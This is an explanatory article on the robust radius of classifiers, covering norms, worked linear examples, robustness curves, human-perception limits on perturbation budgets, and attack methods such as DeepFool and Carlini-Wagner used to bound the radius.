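# Robust radius: how far an input must move before a classifier changes its prediction, and whether training can widen that distance

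## What the robust radius is

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "whale" or "turtle" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "legitimate" for a file. The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier assign it to a different class. Any smaller change, in any direction, leaves the prediction the same. If the radius is small, someone who searches in the right direction can change the prediction with an alteration too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

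A classifier can be highly accurate and still have a small radius. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and changed the pixels so little that people could hardly see a difference. AlexNet then labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". Researchers have since proposed many training methods meant to increase the size of the change needed to alter a prediction. It is a separate question whether these methods widen the radius, whether they also help when the data change, and how much they reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Each answer depends on what exactly one measures.

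### Scores, boundaries and norms

An input x is a list of n numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 grey-scale image. A classifier computes one score per class (in a neural network, these scores are the logits) and predicts the class with the highest score, written k(x). The logit margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where this margin is zero. If the scores vary continuously with the input, every path from one predicted class to another meets the boundary, so the shortest change that alters the prediction ends on the boundary or just beyond it.

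Which change is shortest depends on how length is measured, and four norms are common. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that change, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double its ℓ0 size, but the literature calls it one. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels is a change of 784 in ℓ0, 78.4 in ℓ1, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞, while changing a single pixel by 1 is a change of 1 in all four. The first change is therefore larger in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but smaller in ℓ∞, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is stated. The norm also affects what kind of change a search finds. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a limit on ℓ1 produces a few strongly altered pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise.

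With a norm chosen, the radius is the solution of a minimisation problem:

radius of x = the smallest ‖r‖ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Here r is the change to the input, and an r that attains the minimum is a smallest flip. There may be several, all of the same length. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) states the problem in this form for ℓ2 and calls the minimum length the robustness of the classifier at x. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) calls the ℓ∞ version "pointwise robustness", and *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) uses the term "robustness radius". The last two papers use an infimum instead of a minimum because two classes tie exactly on the boundary, so the prediction may change only just past it. In that case there is no shortest flip,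 only flips whose lengths get arbitrarily close to the radius.

Many papers solve a related problem in which they fix a budget ε, the largest change allowed, and look for the change within it that most increases the classifier's loss. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) presents both formulations. The budgeted problem tests whether a change within ε flips the prediction for a given input, and the radius is the smallest budget at which one does. Papers also differ on whether x + r must be a valid input. Szegedy and colleagues require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mostly omit that condition. Adding it rules out some changes that would flip the prediction, so it can only increase the radius or leave it unchanged.

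### Any change of prediction, or a wrong prediction

The definition above doesn't depend on the correct answer, but other definitions do, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) remarks that the literature often leaves the choice implicit. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by whether they compare the new prediction with the old prediction, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the changed input. The first comparison gives the distance to any change of prediction, and the other two give the distance to a wrong prediction.

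The distance to a change of prediction and the distance to a wrong prediction differ when the classifier is already wrong. Suppose it labels a handwritten 3 as an 8, and the nearest input with any other label lies 1.5 away. The distance to a change of prediction is 1.5, just as it would be if 8 were correct. The distance to a wrong prediction is 0, because the prediction is already wrong. An average of the first kind of distance therefore counts stable mistakes as robustness. The extreme case is a classifier that always outputs the same class, since no change to the input alters its prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that only such a constant classifier can have a guaranteed radius at every possible input. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) excludes constant classifiers by defining the average only for non-constant ones.

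The choice of true label also matters. Diochnos and colleagues argue for using the label of the changed input, since a large enough change can turn a 3 into a real 8, and a classifier that then predicts 8 is correct. Their example is a rule that outputs 1 when certain bits of the input are all 1. A classifier identical to this rule is correct on every input, changed or not. But flipping one relevant bit of an all-ones input changes its prediction, which would count as an error if compared with the original label. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because changed inputs usually have no labels. The definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original input and none of the changes considered alters the true class. Very small changes to an image seem unlikely to alter its true class, so the definitions should agree on images that the classifier gets right.

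The robust radius of an input can be defined as the distance to the nearest change of prediction, whether or not the original prediction is correct. When accuracy also matters, misclassified inputs are given a radius of zero. Wang and colleagues use the term "astuteness" for the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a radius of at least r.

### The linear case, worked through

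The minimisation can be solved exactly for a linear classifier with two classes. This classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts a class from the sign of f(x). Since f(x) is the difference between the two classes' scores, |f(x)| is the logit margin.

To reach the boundary, a change r must bring f to zero, which means w·r = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of given length can do:

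|w·r| ≤ (dual norm of w) × ‖r‖

The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. (In general ℓp pairs with ℓq, where q = p/(p − 1).) Any r that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of at least |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. For each of these norms some r attains equality, so the bound is the radius:

radius = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12.

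| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Radius | Smallest flip | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 12/5 = 2.4 | (−1.44, −1.92) | (1.56, 0.08) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (−12/7, −12/7) | (9/7, 2/7) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 12/4 = 3 | (0, −3) | (3, −1) |

All three points satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, so they lie on the boundary, and any step beyond them flips the prediction. In ℓ2, the shortest change is parallel to the weight vector. In ℓ∞, every coordinate moves by the same amount, since moving fewer of them would not reduce the distance. In ℓ1, only the coordinate with the largest weight changes. Restricting which inputs are allowed can increase the radius. In the ℓ1 row, if coordinates may not be negative, (3, −1) is not allowed, so the smallest remaining change is (−4/3, −2) and the radius grows from 3 to 10/3.

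The shortest route to the boundary runs along w. In n dimensions, a random direction lines up with w so poorly that an input moving that way must typically go about √n times as far to reach the same boundary. For 784 pixels, that factor is 28. Neural networks behave similarly. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and the network still labeled 51% of the barely readable results correctly. When they used deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel instead, it labeled none correctly. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence about the radius.

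With more than two classes, every rival class has its own boundary, and the radius is the distance to the nearest one. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each rival's gap in score by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, then take the smallest result. The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. If the runner-up trails by 2 and the weight difference has norm 4, its boundary is 0.5 away, but a third class that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 10 is only 0.3 away. Bastani and colleagues search only towards the runner-up to save time, which is one reason their method can overestimate the radius.

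### Why a larger margin need not mean a larger radius

The formula also shows that a larger logit margin does not imply a larger radius. Multiplying w and b by 10 gives w = (30, 40) and b = −50. The score at (3, 2) rises from 12 to 120, but the ℓ2 norm of the weights rises from 5 to 50, so the radius is still 2.4. Every input keeps the same prediction. If b is then changed to −150, the score is 90 + 80 − 150 = 20, which is still higher than the original 12, but the radius falls to 20/50 = 0.4.

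The same rescaling works on any neural network whose last layer is linear. Multiplying that layer's weights and constants by 10 makes every margin ten times larger and every reported probability more extreme without moving the boundary. Larger margins or higher confidence after training therefore do not show that the radius has grown, unless a paper also shows that the scores do not change correspondingly faster as the input moves. Within one two-class linear classifier, inputs with larger margins do have larger radii, because all inputs share the same w. In a network, the steepness of the scores varies from place to place, so an input with a larger margin can have a smaller radius.

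### From one input to a test set

A classifier's radius varies from input to input, and researchers usually summarise the radii in one of two ways. They either report the mean radius or pick a budget ε and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within that budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes treating robustness as a function of ε instead of measuring it at a single value. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Its height at each ε is the share of inputs whose radius exceeds ε, counting misclassified inputs as having radius zero. The curve starts at clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered data, and falls or stays flat as ε grows. Some papers plot the complement, the share of vulnerable inputs, so their curves rise.

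Suppose five inputs have radii 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, and the classifier gets the first one wrong. The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at 80%, then drops to 60% at ε = 0.1, 20% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.8. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 is therefore 60%. The mean radius is 1.5/5 = 0.3.

The area under the curve is the same number, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.3. Each of the five inputs adds one fifth to the height of the curve while ε is below its radius, so it contributes a strip one fifth high and as wide as its radius. The strips add up to the sum of the radii divided by five. The same argument works for any number of inputs, and for a continuous distribution the sum becomes an integral of the curve from zero to infinity.

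Neither summary can replace the curve. Five inputs that each have a radius of 0.3 have the same mean as the first set, but their robust accuracy is 100% at ε = 0.2 and 0% at ε = 0.4, compared with 60% and 20% for the first set. If the largest radius in the first set were 2.8 instead of 0.8, the mean would rise to 0.7, but robust accuracy at every budget below 0.8 would stay the same. The mean summarizes the curve well only when the radii are close together. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports such a case in an artificial task, where the distances are so similar that the mean is close to the budget at which the network is 50% robust.

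### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were studying the distance to a classifier's boundary before deep learning. Support vector machines, which became popular in the 1990s, use the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Older texts often use "margin" for this distance in the input, but newer ones often use it for a gap in the output.

The search for small changes grew out of computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, so the ℓ1 length of a change was the number of additions. The attack pushed the score as low as possible within a maximum distance instead of looking for the shortest flip. They reasoned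 that a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by shifting the detection threshold. They then raised the maximum distance from 0 to 50 and plotted the share of malicious files that got through, with the false alarm rate held at 0.5%, which produced an early robustness curve. Against a linear support vector machine, 5 to 10 added keywords were almost always enough. The attack raised the count of the keyword with the largest weight until it reached its cap, then moved on to the next. This is the ℓ1 flip from the worked example, with a cap on each count.

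In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a classifier predict a chosen label, though they could find it only approximately. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they reported the average distortion per pixel, which can be converted to an ℓ2 length by multiplying by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels in each image. A network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64% had an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or about 1.6 in ℓ2. Three linear classifiers, trained with increasing penalties on large weights, had distortions of 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 per pixel and test errors of 7.4%, 9.4% and 20%. Smaller weights went with larger distortions, as the linear formula would suggest, and the least accurate of the four models had the largest distortion.

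To summarize robustness over a whole test set, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each image's ℓ2 radius by the image's ℓ2 length and average the ratios. The average for GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs, was 0.0019, so moving an image by about 0.2% of its length was enough, on average, to change the prediction. This figure cannot be compared with a mean radius that has not been divided by image length.

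Bastani and colleagues propose two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε, and adversarial severity is the mean radius among those inputs. With the five radii above and ε = 0.2, frequency is 40% and severity is 0.05. A lower severity counts as worse, but severity can fall when a classifier improves. If two inputs have radii 0.05 and 0.15 and training raises the second to 0.25, that input exceeds ε and drops out of the average, so severity falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important statistic. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) later describes severity as the expected distance, without ε, which is a different quantity.

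### Bounds from above and below

There is no known formula for the robust radius of a deep network like the one for a linear classifier, and an exact search of the input space is generally infeasible, so people compute bounds instead. Any change that alters the prediction gives an upper bound, because the shortest such change can't be longer. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gets upper bounds this way from attacks, which are algorithms that search for such changes. The quality of the bound depends on the search. On one small MNIST network, *DeepFool* put the average ratio at 0.20 and the method of Szegedy and colleagues put it at 0.25, so the network's true average is at most 0.20.

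A lower bound requires a proof that no input within some distance, called a certified radius, gets a different prediction. A failed search isn't a proof, because it may have missed a shorter flip. In the linear case, the upper and lower bounds are equal because Hölder's inequality rules out any shorter flip and the explicit flip shows that the length is enough. The bounds can also be equal for a neural network. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to construct flips and prove them minimal.

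Attacks and certificates usually leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds on the robust radius. If an attack finds a change of length 0.5 that flips the prediction, and a certificate rules out flips up to length 0.2, the radius lies somewhere between the two, and whether the classifier withstands every change of length 0.3 at that input is unknown. This uncertainty also affects comparisons between classifiers. Suppose that after new training the shortest known flip at the same input has length 0.9. The radius may have grown, or the same attack may do worse on the new classifier. A certified radius above 0.5 for the new classifier would show that the radius had grown, because the old classifier's radius was at most 0.5.

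## Choosing the distance and the largest radius worth asking for

Measuring a radius requires first choosing a norm, a scale for the inputs, a range of valid inputs and a sample of inputs to test. A threat model is the full statement of what an attacker may do and wants to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

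### What to fix before measuring

The norm should suit the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for inputs with yes-or-no features. For nearly black-and-white images such as MNIST digits, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) prefers an ℓ∞ limit of about 0.1 to an ℓ2 limit, because changing every pixel by so little cannot turn one digit into another. In malware detection, the size of a change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its damage.

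The size of a radius depends on how the inputs are scaled. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255, so 8/255 means eight steps. If a program then divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 0.5 becomes 2, although the classifier is the same. ℓ2 distances also grow with resolution. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, varied the resolution of the CIFAR-10 photographs from 26×26 to 34×34 pixels. The ℓ2 distance between the two closest photographs of different classes rose from 2.16 to 2.84, almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels.

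The range of valid input values limits the radius. If values run from 0 to 1, a grey image with every value at 0.5 lies within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of every other image. A classifier cannot label the grey image both "cat" and "ship", so it cannot classify a cat and a ship correctly and also keep both predictions unchanged for all inputs within distance 0.5.

The sample should come from data that the classifier did not see in training. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on altered images and attacked it with changes of up to 0.031 in ℓ∞. The network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but on 44% of the test images. Papers differ on whether an input must be classified correctly to be included in the sample. In the earlier example of five inputs, dropping the misclassified one instead of counting its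 radius as zero raises the mean radius from 0.3 to 0.375.

### Converting between norms

A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. For any change r,

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖r‖∞

The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side when all values change by the same amount. A change of 8/255 in every value therefore has an ℓ2 length of 55.4 × 0.0314, or about 1.74. The radii obey the same inequality:

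ℓ∞ radius ≤ ℓ2 radius ≤ √n × ℓ∞ radius

If no change shorter than 0.5 in ℓ2 flips the prediction, then no change that alters each value by less than 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or only about 2.3/255, can flip it either.

| Known radius | Lowest possible radius in the other norm | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | ℓ2: 0.031 | ℓ2: 1.74 |
| ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ∞: 2.3/255 | ℓ∞: 0.5 |

These ranges are wide because the ratio of the ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ radius depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier, the ratio is the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by their ℓ2 norm. It was 7/5 in the worked example, and would be 55.4 for a classifier that weights all 3,072 values equally and 1 for a classifier that uses only one.

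Suppose one paper reports 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and another reports 70% at 0.5 in ℓ2. These numbers don't show which classifier is better. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ allowance, but it lets them change at most 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255. To be compared, both classifiers need to be tested with the same norm and radius. This matters even more when they were trained differently, because according to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), classifiers trained on altered inputs are robust mostly to the kind of change they were trained on.

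*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that, even within one norm, a ranking at one ε may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one. Conversions between norms also depend on how a paper counts input dimensions. Kienitz and colleagues ignore the colour channels and treat a CIFAR-10 image as 1,024 pixels, so a change of 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of 1.00 instead of 1.74.

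### When holding the answer is a mistake

Because a large enough change can turn one digit into another, a classifier can err by keeping its answer. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, warned that training for robustness in a norm can make this error more common. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then measured it on MNIST. Their program found the closest training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter a test digit within an ℓ∞ budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones changed. With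 a budget of 0.4, 37% and 88% did.

One network tested on the digits altered by up to 0.4 came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 could move its prediction from the correct original label. The network gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automatically generated examples, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples, though a person drew those to change the class, so that figure doesn't estimate how the network would do on typical inputs. The proof is valid, but the network's answers can still be wrong because a change of up to 0.4 can alter which digit people see. A radius of 0.4 is therefore too large to ask for on MNIST.

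Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits, and even those trained with budgets under 0.1 did worse than a network with no such training.

On CIFAR-10, many papers use a radius of 8/255. According to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), images changed by that much look like the originals, while at 16/255 some look partly modified. The paper therefore requires a classifier to keep its prediction at 16/255 only where a person would. Even 8/255 may be slightly too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study on images produced by attacking their best network at 8/255. They estimate that people would give the original label to only about 90% of the attacked test set. The share is probably higher for attacks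 on ordinary networks, since earlier work they cite found that images made to fool a robust network fool people more easily.

### Two limits computed from the data

Labelling altered images by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for a limit that they can calculate. Yang and colleagues use the distance between classes. If the closest two examples from different classes are 2r apart, a classifier that is right about both cannot hold both answers beyond r, because the two regions would overlap. So r is the largest radius that all examples can share. It is also attainable in principle, by a classifier that knows every member of every class and picks the class with the nearest member. An input less than r from some dog is more than r from everything that isn't a dog. (Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, an argument that belongs with the costs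 of a wider radius.)

In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, so r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, r is 0.047, or 12/255. Because the limit depends on a single pair, one bad example can make it too small. SVHN contains a duplicated image with conflicting labels, which would make r zero, and Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training examples before calculating r.

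Half the separation is an optimistic limit because a data set usually doesn't contain the nearest possible member of another class, and adding data can only shrink the separation. On MNIST, half the separation is 0.37, yet people relabelled a quarter of the handmade digits at a distance of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, slightly below the limit of 27/255, reliably fooled human labellers.

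Kienitz and colleagues propose a limit called R*, which also takes account of the space between examples. They calculate it in ℓ2 as follows:

1. Take an example x and find its n nearest neighbours in another class, where n is the number of values in an input.
2. Form the convex hull of those neighbours, meaning all their weighted averages, and find the point in it closest to x.
3. Record the distance from x to that point, and repeat for every other class and every example. R* is the smallest distance found.

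In two dimensions, suppose x is at (0, 0) and its neighbours from the other class are at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each neighbour is √10 ≈ 3.16 away, so half the separation is 1.58. But the point midway between the neighbours, (1, 0), is only 1 away from x. Training the classifier to keep x's label out to 1.58 would therefore require it to give (1, 0) that label too. A straight boundary cannot meet that requirement and still classify both neighbours correctly.

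| Data set | Half the separation, ℓ∞ (Yang) | Half the separation, ℓ2 (Kienitz) | R*, ℓ2 (Kienitz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.369 | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | – | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.255 |

R* is a tighter limit than half the separation on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but a looser one on the two simpler sets. The SVHN figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as 0.255 in one place and 0.525 in another. On CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578, which is the ℓ2 length of a change of about 2.7/255 in all 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore includes many changes longer than R*, but most of them don't lead towards another class and would do no harm.

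Half the separation follows from geometry alone, but how strictly R* limits training depends on a judgement about what the averaged images show. For CIFAR-10, Kienitz and colleagues examined the 132 points that lie closer to an example than half the overall separation. Most were strongly blurred versions of the original with no recognisable object. They conclude that such images have no proper label, and that a classifier trained to keep the original label is learning from label noise. One could reply that a blurred image of a horse should still be labelled a horse.

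They tested the consequences of exceeding R* by adding averaged images to the training data, which isn't the same as adversarial training with a budget above R*. For CIFAR-10 they added 26,608 images, each less than half as far from its original as the original's nearest neighbour in another class. When the added images kept the original labels, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose from 52% to 60% under Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell under three of the four kinds of blur (from 69% to 65% for defocus blur) but rose from 32% to 42% under Gaussian blur. When the added images took the neighbours' label instead, ordinary test accuracy improved on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN. The paper's claim that exceeding R* reduces robustness therefore holds for only some kinds of change.

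### Can any norm ball draw the line?

All these limits assume that a single distance can separate harmless changes from meaningful ones, which Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) dispute in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a shift in saturation left it a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into something else. Any ℓ∞ budget large enough to include the three harmless changes therefore also includes the fourth.

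Switching to a better distance is hard. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could label every input correctly by giving it the class of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

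Muthukumar and colleagues settle for an approximation called projected displacement. For an image x, they select 50 representative training images from each other class and treat the direction from x to each of them as unsafe. They then calculate how far a change moves x along each unsafe direction, divide by half the distance from x to that image, and keep the largest result. A score of 1 means the change has moved x halfway toward one of these images. If x is at (0, 0) and the only such image is at (4, 0), a change of (2, 0) scores 1, while (0, 2) and (−2, 0) score 0, though all three have the same ℓ2 length.

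Of the four changes to the rose hip image, saturation scores 0.38, noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and the harmful change 3.16. The order is right, but a cut-off at 1 would wrongly exclude the motion blur. The factor of one half and the 50 images per class are rules of thumb. A change could alter the class and still score low if none of the chosen images represents its direction.

The distance measure affects how classifiers rank. Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six robust ImageNet classifiers at 16/255 in ℓ∞, then repeated the test allowing only changes that also had a low projected displacement. Robust accuracy rose for all six, as it should when fewer changes are allowed. XCiT-L12 rose from 4%, the lowest of the six, to 17%, overtaking a classifier that rose from 5% to 13%. The accuracies in the second test are probably too high, because the attack searched the whole ℓ∞ ball and only then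 moved its results into the smaller set.

Another approach is to test a classifier against the worst case of a specific distortion. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) optimises effects such as snowfall to mislead a classifier, and finds that light snow placed this way lowers accuracy more than heavy snow placed at random.

Defenders of norm balls accept most of this criticism. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp setting "highly limited" but value it for being well defined, and think a classifier that fails there will almost certainly also fail in more realistic settings. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within a norm ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition that made it possible to compare methods quantitatively. This defence works only for radii too small to change the true class. On MNIST at 0.4, keeping the original answer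 is often an error, so it can't be a requirement. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that changes its answer within 2/255 has almost certainly failed, but one that scores below 100% at 8/255 may be right about some of the images counted as errors.

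## Searching for the smallest flip

Once the norm, the input range and the sample are settled, the researcher searches for a short flip at each input. The length of any flip is an upper bound on the radius, so the researcher can run several attacks on one input and keep the shortest flip. Running more attacks, or running them for longer, can lower the bound but never raise it.

If an attack misses a short flip, the input counts as robust at budgets where it isn't. The robustness curve measured on a test set therefore lies on or above the true curve at every budget, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare the problem to looking for bugs in software, where failing to find one doesn't show that there are none.

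### Fixed budgets and shortest changes

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families, which match the two ways of stating the problem. A fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging change of size at most ε, and a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step takes the input outside the budget, moves it back inside.

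A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction on each input, so a single run yields robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack yields it at only one. The minimum-norm problem is harder because a prediction either changes or doesn't, and gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly.

Binary search turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 for ℓ∞ (or 1 for ℓ2) and double the budget after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly test the midpoint. Suppose an attack can flip an input whenever the budget is at least 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, budgets of 1, 2 and 4 fail and 8 succeeds. Six more runs, at 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, place the attack's threshold between 5.25 and 5.3125. The robust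 radius is therefore at most 5.3125/255, but it may be below 5.25/255, because another attack could succeed at a budget where this one failed.

Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per input, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. A search with ten runs therefore has 200 queries for each run, or about 100 gradient steps. APGD, a fixed-budget attack that uses a form of projected gradient descent and adjusts its own step size, still did very well in their tests when converted this way.

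### DeepFool: solving the linear problem repeatedly

DeepFool applies the formula for a linear classifier over and over. At the current point, it does the following:

1. Replace each class's score with its linear approximation, using the score's value and gradient at that point.
2. Calculate the distance to each rival's boundary in this approximation, and pick the nearest.
3. Move to that boundary.
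4. If the prediction hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.

The steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 at the end.

One example is a classifier with two inputs that predicts a class from the sign of f(x) = x₁² + x₂. Its boundary is the curve x₂ = −x₁², and the gradient of f is (2x₁, 1). The input starts at (1, 0.25), its coordinates can take any value, and distance is measured in ℓ2.

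| | Point | f | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (1, 0.25) | 1.25 | (2, 1) | −(1.25/5) × (2, 1) = (−0.5, −0.25) |
| Step 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | (1, 1) | −(0.25/2) × (1, 1) = (−0.125, −0.125) |
| After step 2 | (0.375, −0.125) | 0.016 | | |

The two moves add up to (−0.625, −0.375), and after them f is still slightly positive. Multiplying the total by 1.02 gives (−0.6375, −0.3825), a change of length 0.743. This moves the input to (0.3625, −0.1325), where f is −0.001 and the prediction has flipped.

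The true radius is 0.707, since the nearest boundary point is (0.5, −0.25). DeepFool overshoots it by 5% because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original input. The first step followed the slope at (1, 0.25), which leans too far towards x₁, and no later step corrected this.

The error can be much larger. If f(x) = x₂ − x₁² and the input is (0, 5), the gradient points straight up, so DeepFool moves straight down and reports a flip of length 5.1, even though the boundary passes within 2.2 of the input on either side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the shortest flip, though they believe its results are usually close.

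DeepFool's main advantage is speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and its flips were slightly shorter (an average of 0.023 of the image's length against 0.024). The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its flips averaged 0.12. They were longer partly because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave that method one ε for all images, large enough to flip 90% of them, and measured the results in ℓ2 although the method is built for ℓ∞.

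### The Carlini–Wagner attack: distance plus a penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the length of the change and its effect on the prediction into a single quantity. For a chosen target class, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖r‖₂² + c × max(highest other score − target's score, 0)

The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the length.

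In the example above, the penalty is c × max(f, 0). With c = 0.5, the minimum is at (0.67, 0), where f is still 0.44, so the prediction doesn't flip. With c = 1, the minimum is at (0.5, −0.25), the nearest boundary point. A larger c has the same minimum in theory, but in practice the penalty then dominates the length in gradient descent, which can settle on a longer flip. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that gives a flip. On MNIST, that choice came within 5% of the length found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

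The attack runs 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, though 1,000 were usually enough to get close to the optimum. The full search takes 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. Estimating the radius requires running the attack against every rival class and keeping the shortest distance, so a ten-class problem can take 1.8 million steps per image. Gradient descent can also get stuck, so the attack restarts from random points no farther from the image than the shortest flip found so far.

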